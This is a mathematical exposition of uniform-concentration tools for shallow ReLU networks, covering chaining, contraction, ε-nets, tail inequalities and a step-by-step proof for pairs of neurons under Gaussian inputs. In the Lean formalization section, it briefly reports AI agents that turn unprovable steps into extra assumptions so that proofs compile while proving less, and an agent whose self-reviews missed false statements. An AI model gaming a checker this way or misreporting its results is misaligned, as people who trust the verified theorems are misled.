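‖g − h‖_n = √((1/n) Σ_i (g(x_i) − h(x_i))²).

The squared distance between two indicators is the fraction of samples on which they disagree. The *covering number* N(u) is the smallest number of functions such that every g in the class is within distance u of one of them.

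For a class of finite VC dimension V, N(u) has a bound that does not depend on n. Let M be the size of the largest set of patterns that pairwise disagree on more than a fraction u² of the sample. Every other pattern lies within u of one in this set, since otherwise we could add it, so N(u) ≤ M. Suppose we draw k of the n points at random, with replacement. Two of the M patterns agree on all k draws with probability at most (1 − u²)^k ≤ exp(−ku²), and there are fewer than M²/2 pairs. If k = (2 ln M)/u², the expected number of pairs that agree on every draw is below 1, so all M patterns differ from one another on some choice of k points. Then M ≤ Π(k) ≤ (ek/V)^V. Solving for M gives N(u) ≤ (2e/u²)^(2V), apart from rounding k to an integer.

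David Haussler removed the 2 from the exponent in 1995, in a paper on packing points in the Boolean cube to which *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (2026) owes its name:

N(u) ≤ e(V + 1) (2e/u²)^V.

Many proofs instead use a version from van der Vaart and Wellner's 1996 textbook, which leaves the constant unspecified. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) does this.

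The chain itself consists of covers at the scales u_j = 2^(−j). At scale 1 the zero function is enough, because no indicator is further than 1 from it. Let g_j be the element of the j-th cover nearest to g, with g_0 = 0, and write

g = (g_1 − g_0) + (g_2 − g_1) + (g_3 − g_2) + ...

On the sample, this sum has finitely many terms, because two different patterns on n points are at least 1/√n apart. The link g_j − g_{j−1} has length at most u_j + u_{j−1} = 3u_j, and there are at most N(u_j)² possible links at that scale. Massart's lemma therefore bounds the contribution of the links at scale u_j by 6u_j √(ln N(u_j)/n).

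Since u_j = 2(u_j − u_{j+1}) and N(u) decreases in u, the sum over scales is at most an integral:

E sup (1/n) Σ_i s_i g(x_i) ≤ (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u from 0 to 1/2.

This is *Dudley's entropy integral*, named after Richard Dudley, who introduced such integrals in 1967 for Gaussian processes. It bounds the signed sum without an absolute value. For half-spaces through the origin and inputs with a density, the absolute value is unnecessary, because replacing w by −w turns g into 1 − g and reverses the sign of the deviation.

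Haussler's bound makes √(ln N(u)) at most √V times the square root of a constant plus 2 ln(1/u). This grows without limit as u approaches 0, but so slowly that the area under it is finite. (For comparison, the integral of √(ln(1/u)) from 0 to 1 is √π/2.) The result is

E sup |P_n g − Pg| ≤ C √(V/n),

with no logarithm of n. The sum neuron above shows that for Gaussian inputs the rate √(d/n) cannot be improved.

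Chaining is better than Massart's lemma for proving a rate, but it gives a larger numerical bound at any practical sample size. With V = 20, the integral is 1.13 √V, so C is about 27 and the bound at n = 10,000 is 1.2, although two frequencies can differ by at most 1. Massart's lemma gave 0.34. With these constants, chaining gives the smaller bound only when n/V exceeds 10³⁹.

Dudley's integral also applies to classes of functions that take a continuum of values. The classical versions require the functions to be bounded or have light tails, but Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, derive inequalities of the same type without either assumption.

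### Contraction for ReLU outputs

The output σ(w·x) of a ReLU neuron varies continuously with w, and for bounded weights its complexity has a bound that needs no counting at all. The tool is the contraction principle of Ledoux and Talagrand. Suppose φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b. Then

E sup Σ_i s_i φ(g(x_i)) ≤ L · E sup Σ_i s_i g(x_i).

The proof removes φ from one sample at a time. Fix all the signs except s_1, and let A(g) be the rest of the sum. Averaging over the two values of s_1 gives

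½ sup over g and h of [A(g) + A(h) + φ(g(x_1)) − φ(h(x_1))].

The difference of the φ terms is at most L|g(x_1) − h(x_1)|. Exchanging g and h does not change A(g) + A(h), so removing the absolute value bars leaves the supremum unchanged. The resulting bound is the average over s_1 of sup [A(g) + s_1 L g(x_1)]. Repeating the step for the other samples finishes the proof.

The ReLU has Lipschitz constant L = 1, so it remains to bound the complexity of the linear functions w·x. The supremum of w·(Σ_i s_i x_i) over ‖w‖ ≤ B is B‖Σ_i s_i x_i‖. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) then expands the squared length ‖Σ_i s_i x_i‖². The signs are independent, so every cross term s_i s_j has mean zero, and E‖Σ_i s_i x_i‖² = Σ_i ‖x_i‖². For inputs of length at most R, the complexity without absolute values is therefore at most BR/√n.

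Taking absolute values doubles this bound and symmetrisation doubles it again, so the expected uniform deviation of the neuron's output is at most 4BR/√n. With B = R = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.04 for any input dimension d. The bound does depend on d if the length of the inputs grows with d. For example, standard Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so the bound becomes about 4B√(d/n).

*Solving Convolution-type Integral Equations using Preconditioned Neural Operators* (2026) uses contraction in this way for neurons with an output weight, aσ(w·x). It also applies contraction to squares of bounded functions, which is possible because z² is 2b-Lipschitz for |z| ≤ b. The same method turns a bound on a network's outputs into a bound on its loss.

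Products of two different neurons require more, because σ(w·x)σ(v·x) depends on two numbers, w·x and v·x. Such products appear when one squares a network's output. Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, handles them with Maurer's vector contraction inequality. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) states the inequality as allowing one to replace an L-Lipschitz function of several coordinates by the sum of its coordinates, each with its own independent signs, while multiplying the resulting bound by √2 L.

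Bach takes w, v and all inputs in the unit ball. Write a = w·x and b = v·x for one pair of neurons, and a' and b' for another. All four numbers lie between −1 and 1, so

|σ(a)σ(b) − σ(a')σ(b')| ≤ |a − a'| + |b − b'| ≤ √2 √((a − a')² + (b − b')²).

The product is therefore √2-Lipschitz, and vector contraction gives a total factor of √2 · √2 = 2. The supremum then separates into one part for w and one for v, each with expectation at most √n. This gives 4√n, or 8√n with absolute values, and dividing by n leaves a complexity of at most 8/√n. By symmetrisation, the largest deviation of a product from its mean, over all pairs of neurons, is at most 16/√n in expectation. This bound again doesn't depend on the dimension, and it equals 0.16 at n = 10,000.

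### Gradients and the jump in the derivative

The matrix M(w, w') from the gradient also involves products over two neurons, but the factors are indicators. An indicator jumps from 0 to 1 when w·x crosses zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant and contraction does not apply.

A better proof of contraction could not fix this, because the on/off patterns do not depend on the length of w. Neurons with 0 < ‖w‖ ≤ B produce the same patterns for every B > 0, so a complexity bound proportional to B would hold for arbitrarily small B and force the complexity to be zero. But if the samples are linearly independent, then for every choice of signs some neuron is on exactly where s_i = +1, so the complexity is at least 1/2.

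One can smooth the jump by replacing the indicator with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width h. The ramp is 1/h-Lipschitz and differs from the indicator only for inputs that fall within that interval. For unit weights and standard Gaussian inputs, the probability of falling there is at most 0.4h. Contraction bounds the deviation of the ramp by (2/h)√(d/n), and the best choice of h gives a total bound of about 1.8 (d/n)^(1/4). In the example with d = 20, this is 0.38 at n = 10,000, close to the 0.34 obtained by counting. At n = 100,000 it is 0.21, compared with 0.12 for counting, because the fourth root falls more slowly than the counting bound. Smoothing also requires that few inputs lie near any neuron's boundary, while counting makes no assumption about the distribution.

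Lamperski and Salapaka (2024), in *Function Gradient Approximation with Random Shallow ReLU Networks with Control Applications*, approximate a smooth function and its gradient by a network of m random ReLU neurons, and want the error to be small at every input x in a ball. The network's output is Lipschitz in x, so they check the function error on a finite grid of inputs. The network's gradient is discontinuous, so they need a different method for the gradient error. They fix the m random neurons, use the VC dimension to show that at most (m + 1)^(d+1) patterns arise as x varies, and bound the maximum over those patterns. The gradient error is of order √(ln(m)/m) for fixed d.

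The last step uses a ready-made lemma with a large constant. For a class of VC dimension V with values between 0 and 1, the lemma bounds the deviation by 8√(V ln(n + 1)/n), which is 1.09 for V = 20 and n = 10,000. Putting the same count, (n + 1)^V, directly into Massart's lemma gives a bound of 0.38.

### Where these proofs go wrong

Some papers define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value and others without, so the constants in their theorems differ. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) leaves the constant in its contraction step unspecified for this reason. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) uses the definition without the absolute value.

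Mixing the definitions of Rademacher complexity with and without absolute values can produce false statements. For a class that contains only the constant function 1, the complexity is zero without absolute values and about 0.8/√n with them. If the class includes the zero function, as it does for ReLU neurons with ‖w‖ ≤ B, Bach shows that the absolute value increases the complexity by at most a factor of 2. This factor is easy to miss for neurons aσ(w·x) with |a| ≤ C. Since a may be negative, the supremum over a equals C times an absolute value, and a proof that pulls out only C can lose the factor of 2.

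The signs must also be independent of the data. Suppose we fix one neuron g that is on for half of all inputs, and swap x_i and x_i' whenever g(x_i) < g(x_i'). Every difference is then 0 or 1, and their average stays close to 1/2 as n grows. The swap no longer preserves the distribution of the pair, so the step that introduced the signs fails. It fails for the same reason if we use the training labels as signs and the labels depend on the inputs.

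The third mistake is to read a bound on the expectation as one that holds with high probability. From an expectation of 0.34 alone, Markov's inequality gives only the useless bound of 34 at 99% confidence. For bounded functions, McDiarmid's inequality gives a much better bound, because changing one sample has a limited effect. For a class of indicators, such a change moves the uniform deviation by at most 1/n, so the inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the bound on the expectation, which is 0.015 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. The total of 0.36 matches what the 1971 inequality gives for the same example. When the inputs are Gaussian, the entries of M are unbounded and this step needs tail estimates.

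### Machine-checked proofs

Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions. Two Lean libraries now contain most of the tools above.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked symmetrisation with its factor 2, Massart's lemma, and McDiarmid's inequality. For functions bounded by b, they combine the first and last of these into

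Pr(uniform deviation ≥ 2 Rad(G) + ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2b²)).

They also verified the BR/√n bound for linear functions and a version of Dudley's integral that starts at some ε > 0 and adds 4ε for the part of the chain it leaves out. The library has separate definitions of the complexity with and without absolute values, and lemmas for moving between them. It does not cover contraction.

Their theorem holds for countable classes, and for uncountable ones if the functions vary continuously with the parameters. ReLU outputs satisfy this continuity condition, but the indicators 1{w·x ≥ 0} do not, so the theorem applies directly to the indicators only when the weights are restricted to a countable set, such as the rational ones.

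Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in about 500 hours of supervised work with an AI agent. They proved Dudley's integral bound for general sub-Gaussian processes, with constant 12√2, and applied it to least-squares regression. Three of the statements the agent was trying to prove were false. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a function that was not monotone; comparisons of this kind turn the chaining sum into an integral. The agent's own reviews missed all three errors, which people found by constructing counterexamples.

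Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, describe how an AI agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an extra assumption. The proof then compiles but can establish less than its title suggests, so they trace every hypothesis back to the source text.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete Lean proof that gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, fits the training data for very wide two-layer networks. An earlier version assumed a bound on how far each neuron moves, which the current version proves. The proof requires concentration only over the random neurons at initialization. Because these neurons are independent, it can use an inequality for sums of independent matrices instead of a uniform bound over weights.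 The activation must have a Lipschitz derivative, so the result covers tanh but not ReLU.

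## Covering the sphere of directions and controlling the tails

Pattern counting and symmetrisation handle the neurons w and w' in M(w, w'), but the operator norm of M(w, w') also involves every unit vector u. An *ε-net* is a finite set of points on the unit sphere such that every point of the sphere lies within distance ε of one of them, so it reduces these directions to finitely many. A union bound over the net covers all directions, provided the failure probability at each point is exponentially small in d.

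### The size of a net

In *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, Vershynin (2010) compares volumes to prove that the unit sphere in d dimensions has a 1/4-net of at most 9^d points. We can build an ε-net by picking points on the sphere one at a time, each at least ε from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point on the sphere is then within ε of a chosen point, since otherwise we could still add it.

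Now draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each of the N chosen points. The balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside the ball of radius 1 + ε/2 around the origin. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d, so N(ε/2)^d ≤ (1 + ε/2)^d, which gives

N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d.

For ε = 1/4 this bound is 9^d, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ points in 20 dimensions. The proof only uses the number of points, so nobody has to construct them. In the plane the bound allows 81 points, though 13 are enough. The number of points must still grow exponentially with d, because a ball of radius 1/4 centred on the sphere covers at most a fraction ½ · 4^(−(d−1)) of it, so every 1/4-net has at least 2 · 4^(d−1) points.

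### From the net to the norm

The length of a vector b is at most 4/3 of its largest projection v·b onto a point v of a 1/4-net of the unit sphere. For nonzero b, let u = b/‖b‖, so that u·b = ‖b‖, and let v be a net point within 1/4 of u. Then (u − v)·b ≤ ‖b‖/4, so v·b ≥ ¾‖b‖.

For a symmetric matrix A, the norm is at most twice the largest value of |uᵀAu| on the net. Choose a unit vector u with |uᵀAu| = ‖A‖ and a net point v within 1/4 of it. Then

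uᵀAu − vᵀAv = uᵀA(u − v) + (u − v)ᵀAv,

and both terms on the right are at most ‖A‖/4 in absolute value. Hence |vᵀAv| ≥ ‖A‖/2.

The same argument gives a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) for any ε < 1/2. If the net is too coarse, uᵀAu can be zero at every point of the net even though A is not zero. For example, the four diagonal directions in the plane form a net with ε = 0.77, and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 has norm 1, but uᵀAu = 0 at all four points. A finer net gives a smaller factor but has more points. For sub-Gaussian tails, the net's contribution to the final bound is proportional to √(ln(1 + 2/ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.96 at ε = 1/4 and about 2.14 at the best choice, ε = 0.06. Most authors keep 1/4 because they do not track constants.

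The second lemma requires A to be symmetric. For example, a 90° rotation of the plane has norm 1, but uᵀAu = 0 for every u. For a general matrix, one must bound uᵀAv over the 81^d pairs of net points. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* does this even though its matrices are symmetric. Using pairs doubles the logarithm of the number of cases, so it affects only the constant.

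Both lemmas hold for each vector or matrix separately, with no probability involved, so the same net serves all neurons at once:

sup over w, w' of ‖M − EM‖ ≤ 2 max over u in the net of sup over w, w' of |uᵀ(M − EM)u|.

It remains to bound the inner supremum for a fixed u, from a net that does not depend on the sample.

### The price of a union bound

The net has 9^d, or about e^(2.2d), points, so the union bound requires a failure probability below e^(−2.2d) at each point. Chaining bounds the expected supremum for each u, but this does not control the maximum over the net. For example, suppose one net point, chosen uniformly at random, has deviation 9^d μ and all the others have deviation zero. The expected deviation at each point is then μ, but the maximum over the net is always 9^d μ.

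A tail bound avoids this. If the bound fails at each point of the net with probability at most e^(−t), then t = 3d makes the total failure probability at most e^(−0.8d), or about 10⁻⁷ for d = 20. With a sub-Gaussian tail, the deviation is of order √(t/n), which is of order √(d/n) when t = 3d. The expected supremum has the same order, so the net changes only the constant. Tinaz and colleagues choose t as a constant multiple of d for this reason.

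The matrix (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ for standard Gaussian inputs gives a simple numerical example, since it has no neurons and its mean is the identity. For one direction u, Bernstein's inequality with σ² = b = 4 bounds the probability of a deviation above s ≤ 1 by 2 exp(−ns²/8). At n = 10,000, a deviation above 0.065 therefore has probability at most about 1%. In 20 dimensions, the same 1% bound over all 9²⁰ net points requires a threshold of 0.20, and doubling this bounds the norm of the matrix's difference from the identity by 0.40. The actual norm is about 2√(d/n) + d/n = 0.09, from the limit law for Gaussian matrices that Vershynin quotes. The net argument gives the right order in d and n, but its bound is about four times too large.

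### Tails for a supremum

When the problem includes neurons, the quantity at each net point is itself a supremum Z over w and w'. Proofs usually bound its expectation EZ by chaining, then bound Z − EZ from above with a separate inequality.

*McDiarmid's inequality* requires that replacing one sample x_i change Z by at most a fixed number c_i. It then gives

Pr(Z ≥ EZ + s) ≤ exp(−2s²/Σ_i c_i²).

For functions whose values span a range r, each c_i is r/n, so the excess is at most r√(t/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). This bound is convenient for indicators, where r = 1, but loose for functions that take large values only rarely.

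*Bousquet's inequality* replaces most of the dependence on the range by dependence on the variance. If the functions lie between 0 and r and have variance at most v, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

Z ≤ EZ + √(2t(v + 2r EZ)/n) + rt/(3n).

This bound covers deviations in one direction, and a second application covers the other. Splitting the square root and using 2√(xy) ≤ x + y gives 2EZ + √(2tv/n) + 4rt/(3n), which is the form Tinaz and colleagues use.

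For a Gaussian input x, consider the function obtained by capping (u·x)² at 20 and multiplying it by a neuron's indicator. Its range is 20, but its variance is at most 3/2, because the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3 and the half-space where the neuron is active contributes half of it. With d = 20, t = 60 and n = 10,000, McDiarmid's inequality gives a high-probability upper bound of EZ + 1.10, while Bousquet's gives 2EZ + 0.29.

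Bousquet's result belongs to a line of work that began with Michel Talagrand. Adamczak (2007), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, traces it through Massart, who gave the first explicit constants, to Klein and Rio, who improved them and also covered the lower tail. Adamczak then removes the assumption of boundedness. Suppose the largest absolute value of any function in the class at a random input is sub-exponential with scale K. Then, with failure probability of order e^(−t), Z exceeds (1 + η)EZ by at most

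C√(vt/n) + CKt ln(2n)/n,

where η can be any number between 0 and 1 and C depends on η. The logarithm enters because the largest of n sub-exponential variables has size about K ln n.

Adamczak's proof splits each function in two, according to whether the largest of the functions at a point exceeds a level ρ, set to eight times the expected maximum over the sample. Klein and Rio's inequality controls the bounded part. By Markov's inequality, the chance that any sample point exceeds ρ is at most 1/8, so the other part is zero on the sample with probability at least 7/8. An inequality of Hoffmann-Jørgensen then bounds the expectation of this part, and a theorem of Ledoux and Talagrand extends the bound to its tail.

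*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* applies Adamczak's inequality to each pair of net points, with t slightly above 2d ln 9. The resulting bound is of order √(d/n) + d ln(2n)/n, and the second term is smaller once n exceeds d ln²(2n). Fixing the directions first helps because, if u varied within the class, the largest function value would be ‖x‖², of order d instead of 1, and requiring a failure probability of e^(−d) would add a term of order d²/n to the bound.

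A proof can also avoid the factor ln n by truncating explicitly. It splits a nonnegative function h, such as (u·x)², into min(h, τ) + (h − τ)₊, where τ is a constant and (h − τ)₊ is the excess of h over τ, or zero if there is none. Bousquet's inequality handles the capped part, with its indicators. In the remainder, every indicator is at most 1, so the average of (h − τ)₊ without indicators bounds the contributions of all neurons at once. This leaves a single function for each u, so Bernstein's inequality for sums is enough.

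For a squared standard Gaussian and τ = 20, the mean excess is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The variance of the excess is so small that the linear term dominates in Bernstein's inequality. With b = 4, t = 60 and n = 10,000, this term gives a deviation of 2bt/n = 0.048. The mean excess falls roughly like e^(−τ/2), so τ depends on the desired accuracy but not on n or d.

| Inequality | Applies to | Excess at failure probability of order e^(−t) |
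|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | A supremum over functions of range r | r√(t/(2n)) |
| Bousquet | A supremum over functions of range r and variance at most v | EZ + √(2tv/n) + 4rt/(3n) |
| Adamczak | A supremum over functions with a sub-exponential maximum of scale K | η EZ + C√(vt/n) + CKt ln(2n)/n |
| Bernstein | One sub-exponential function with parameters σ² and b | The larger of √(2σ²t/n) and 2bt/n |

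### McDiarmid's inequality and Gaussian inputs

McDiarmid's inequality is often mistakenly applied to M when the inputs are Gaussian. The resulting bound is trivial because replacing x_i by a sufficiently long vector can change uᵀMu by an arbitrarily large amount, which makes the bounded-difference constant c_i infinite.

A bound of the form exp(−cns²) cannot hold for all s, whatever the constant c. Even without neurons, the average of (u·x_i)² exceeds 1 + s whenever (u·x_1)² alone exceeds n(1 + s). The latter event has probability roughly exp(−n(1 + s)/2), which is larger than exp(−cns²) once s is large.

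If we instead restrict attention to the event that every (u·x_i)² is below some level L and apply McDiarmid's inequality with range L, the required sample size grows like d³ instead of d. The event must fail with probability below 9^(−d), and a squared standard Gaussian exceeds L with probability roughly e^(−L/2), so L has to be at least about 4.4d. The excess L√(t/(2n)) is then of order d√(d/n). With d = 20, n = 10,000 and t = 60, L is about 138 and the excess is 7.6, although the mean of uᵀMu is at most 1/2.

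In 2021, Maurer and Pontil published a version of McDiarmid's inequality that allows unbounded changes with sub-Gaussian tails. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* uses it for averages over random neurons. Replacing one neuron changes such an average by at most a constant times the lengths of the old and new weight vectors, divided by the number of neurons, and these lengths are sub-Gaussian. The changes in M are squares of Gaussians, which are only sub-exponential, so this version does not apply to them.

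### Covering the weights instead of counting patterns

A net can also cover the neuron weights without counting patterns, but a neuron and its nearest net point may have different patterns. For Gaussian inputs, two neurons whose weight vectors are at angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs, because whether they disagree depends only on the projection of x onto the plane of the two weight vectors. The direction of this projection is uniform, and the neurons disagree when it falls in either of two wedges of angle θ. At an angle of 0.01, they disagree on about 32 of 10,000 inputs.

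A net proof must allow for more than 32 sign flips, because it must cover all neighbours of a net point w₀ at once. Moving w₀ by ε can change w₀·x by up to ε‖x‖, or about ε√d, so any sample with |w₀·x| below this value could change sign for some neighbour. For ε = 0.01 and d = 20, there are about 357 such samples among 10,000.

Keeping their share fixed as d grows requires ε to shrink like 1/√d, so the logarithm of the net's size grows like d ln d, which is the usual source of an extra logarithm in net-based proofs. At practical sizes, this adds little compared with a plain count. Keeping the share at 1% in 20 dimensions requires a net with log-size 131, while the closed form of Sauer's lemma gives 144 at n = 10,000. However, chaining removes the logarithm from the counting bound, while a net at a single scale keeps it.

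*Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (2017), by Hand and Voroninski, is an example of such a proof. They study how to recover the input of a random ReLU network from a few linear measurements of its output. Their *weight distribution condition* concerns a layer with k inputs and n neurons, with weight vectors w_1, ..., w_n. It requires that, for all nonzero inputs x and y,

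‖Σ_i 1{w_i·x > 0} 1{w_i·y > 0} w_i w_iᵀ − Q‖ ≤ ε,

where Q is the mean of the sum when the weights are Gaussian with variance 1/n. This is the deviation of M with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. Under this condition and a similar one on the measurements, the squared error has a descent direction everywhere outside small neighbourhoods of the true input and of a negative multiple of it.

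Because the sum jumps as x or y varies, Hand and Voroninski bound each indicator between two continuous ramps of width ε. The upper ramp reaches 1 at zero, where the lower ramp starts to rise. Replacing the indicators with these ramps gives matrices that bound the original from above and below. Since few Gaussian weight vectors lie near any hyperplane, the upper ramp raises the mean by at most ε times the identity. A net argument works for the continuous versions. The proof needs n > ck log k neurons, where c depends on ε.

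*Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) removes the logarithm, so a constant multiple of k neurons is enough. It proves uniform concentration for families of functions that are pseudo-Lipschitz, a weaker condition than Lipschitz. Counting patterns also proves the same result. The bound of Tinaz and colleagues for M applies to the same random matrix, with samples in place of neurons and d in place of k. At fixed accuracy, it needs only a constant multiple of d samples.

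A net over weights is simpler when the proof needs only a one-sided bound. *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2021) shows that if no output weight is negative, a small mean squared error on the training data forces the sum of the output weights to be small. For sigmoid networks (activation 1/(1 + e^(−z))), the paper assumes that w·x is symmetric around zero for every w, that ‖x‖² ≤ Cd with high probability, and that hidden weight vectors have length at most R. If the training error is at most δ² and E|y| = M, then with high probability the sum is at most 3(1 + e)(δ + 2M), whatever the width.

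A net with spacing 1/√(Cd), which has at most (3R√(Cd))^d points, gives this constant. With enough samples, every net neuron has w·x_i ≥ 0 on at least a third of them. Moving to a neighbouring neuron lowers w·x_i by at most 1, so the activation on those samples is still at least 1/(1 + e). Every neuron's average activation is therefore at least 1/(3(1 + e)). Once the average of |y_i| is below 2M, the network's average output is at most δ + 2M. The output weights are nonnegative, so the neurons' contributions cannot cancel, and the bound on the sum of the weights follows. For ReLU and step activations, the results of Gamarnik and colleagues require on the order of d log d samples.

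The jump is also not a problem if the proof concerns the network's output, which is continuous in the weights. In *The Restricted Isometry of ReLU Networks*, Goeßmann and Kutyniok (2020) show that for Gaussian inputs, the sample average of f(x)² lies between 1 − s and 1 + s times its true mean for all shallow ReLU networks f with bounded weights and biases for which that mean is at least 1. They measure the distance between two networks by the sub-Gaussian scale of the difference in their outputs, cover the class in this distance at many scales, and combine the covers by chaining. The required sample size is proportional to d, without a logarithm, but for small s it also grows like the fifth power of the width.

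For indicators, a net over weights can fail, however fine it is, if the data concentrate near hyperplanes. Suppose the d input coordinates are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. The neuron with weights w = (1, −1, 0, ..., 0) is on whenever x_1 ≥ x_2, which has probability 3/4. Almost any rotation of w, however small, makes w·x nonzero for every input, and the neuron is then on with probability exactly 1/2. The original neuron's probability of being on therefore differs by 1/4 from that of almost every neuron near it. The counting bound still holds for these inputs, because it needs no assumption about their distribution.

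## A full proof for pairs of ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs

Tinaz and colleagues combine nets, pattern counts, symmetrisation and tail inequalities into one bound on M(w, w') for all pairs of neurons. Their Lemma 10 concerns n independent standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. For any accuracy δ between 0 and 1/2, if

n ≥ C d log²(1/δ) / δ²,

then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−cd),

‖M(w, w') − EM(w, w')‖ ≤ δ for all unit vectors w and w'.

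The logarithm is natural, and C and c are positive constants that do not depend on n, d or δ. The paper does not compute them. As in the paper, their values can change from line to line.

If α is the angle between w and w', the formula in the paper's appendix gives the mean EM(w, w') the eigenvalue (π − α + sin α)/(2π) along the bisector of w and w', (π − α − sin α)/(2π) along w − w', and (π − α)/(2π) in the other d − 2 directions. For identical neurons, all eigenvalues are 1/2. For perpendicular neurons they are 0.41, 0.09 and 0.25, and for opposite neurons they are all zero. An accuracy of δ = 0.1 is therefore modest relative to these eigenvalues.

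### Reducing the norm and capping the squares

The first step restricts u to a 1/4-net of at most 9^d unit vectors, which increases the bound on the norm by a factor of 2.

Let 1_{w,w'}(x) be the indicator that both neurons are on at x. For a fixed u, the quantity uᵀMu is the sample average of (u·x)² 1_{w,w'}(x). We must still bound the deviation of this average from its mean, simultaneously over all w and w', with a failure probability well below 9^(−d).

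The second step caps the square at a level τ ≥ 1, by writing (u·x)² = F(x) + G(x) with

F = min((u·x)², τ) and G = ((u·x)² − τ)₊.

The deviation of (u·x)² 1_{w,w'} is then at most the deviation of F·1_{w,w'} plus that of G·1_{w,w'}.

The third step treats the remainder G without its indicators. Since u·x is a standard Gaussian variable, its square exceeds t with probability at most 2e^(−t/2). Integrating this tail shows that both PG and P(G²) are at most Ce^(−cτ). Bernstein's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

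(P_n − P)G ≤ C√(e^(−cτ) t/n) + Ct/n,

and the same bound holds for the other sign. Taking t to be a large enough multiple of d makes the total failure probability over the 9^d net points exponentially small in d.

### The capped part

The fourth step bounds the deviation of F·1_{w,w'} over all w and w', first in expectation. After symmetrisation, the proof uses covering numbers for a class of real-valued functions. It bounds them using the *VC-subgraph dimension*, which is the VC dimension of the regions under the functions' graphs. For a fixed F, the set where both neurons are on determines the region under F·1_{w,w'}, so the subgraph dimension is at most the VC dimension of intersections of two half-spaces, which is below 9.4d.

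For functions bounded by τ, a theorem from van der Vaart and Wellner's textbook then bounds the logarithm of the covering number at scale η by Cd log(Aτ/η), where A is another constant. Dudley's integral turns this into

E sup |(P_n − P)(F·1_{w,w'})| ≤ Cτ√(d/n).

Bousquet's inequality converts the expectation into a bound with high probability. The variance of F·1_{w,w'} is at most its second moment, which is at most τ times its mean. The mean is at most 1/2, because each neuron is on for half of a symmetric distribution. With variance at most τ/2 and range τ, the inequality gives, with failure probability of order e^(−t),

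sup |(P_n − P)(F·1_{w,w'})| ≤ Cτ√(d/n) + C√(τt/n) + Cτt/n.

As in the third step, t is a multiple of d.

### The trap in recombining the two parts

The fifth step has to put the indicators back on the remainder. An indicator is at most 1, so G·1_{w,w'} ≤ G. It is tempting to conclude that

(P_n − P)(G·1_{w,w'}) ≤ (P_n − P)G,

which would reduce the problem to the single function G. This inequality is false in general. If f ≤ g, then P_n f ≤ P_n g and Pf ≤ Pg, but the true mean enters the deviation with a minus sign. Replacing f by g can raise Pf by more than it raises P_n f.

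For example, take d = 20, n = 10,000 and τ = 9. On average, 27 of the samples have (u·x)² above 9, and G is zero at all the others. If there are exactly 27, Wendel's formula gives a probability of 99.5% that some neuron w is on at all of them. For such a w, with w' = w, P_n(G·1_{w,w'}) equals P_n G, but P(G·1_{w,w'}) is half of PG because G takes the same value at x and −x. The left side of the tempting inequality therefore exceeds the right side by PG/2.

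Tinaz and colleagues avoid the trap by writing G·1_{w,w'} = G − G(1 − 1_{w,w'}). The function G(1 − 1_{w,w'}) lies between 0 and G, so its deviation is at most P_n G + PG, which equals (P_n − P)G + 2PG. This yields

sup |(P_n − P)(G·1_{w,w'})| ≤ 2|(P_n − P)G| + 2PG.

The paper calls the inequality that results for the whole deviation its "corrected completion bound".

A shorter argument gives a bound half as large. Both P_n(G·1_{w,w'}) and P(G·1_{w,w'}) are nonnegative, so they differ by at most the larger of the two, which is at most max(P_n G, PG) ≤ PG + |(P_n − P)G|.

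The example shows that some multiple of PG is unavoidable. This changes the rest of the proof, because PG does not depend on n and only a higher cap can reduce it. Every other error term goes to zero as n grows, even if τ stays fixed, so the false inequality would let one set τ = 1 and "prove" Lemma 10 without any logarithm.

### Where each factor comes from

Collecting the bounds gives, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−cd),

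sup ‖M − EM‖ ≤ Cτ√(d/n) + C√(τd/n) + C√(e^(−cτ)d/n) + Ce^(−cτ) + Cd/n.

The term τd/n from Bousquet's inequality is omitted because τ√(d/n) is larger when n ≥ d. The proof sets τ = C log(e/δ), which makes e^(−cτ) much smaller than δ. The table lists what each term then requires.

| Term | Origin | Requirement for error δ |
|---|---|---|
| Cτ√(d/n) | Chaining over pairs of neurons, for functions of size up to τ | n ≥ C d τ²/δ² |
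| C√(τd/n) | Variance term in Bousquet's inequality, with t proportional to d | n ≥ C d τ/δ² |
| C√(e^(−cτ)d/n) + Cd/n | Bernstein's inequality for the remainder | n ≥ C d/δ |
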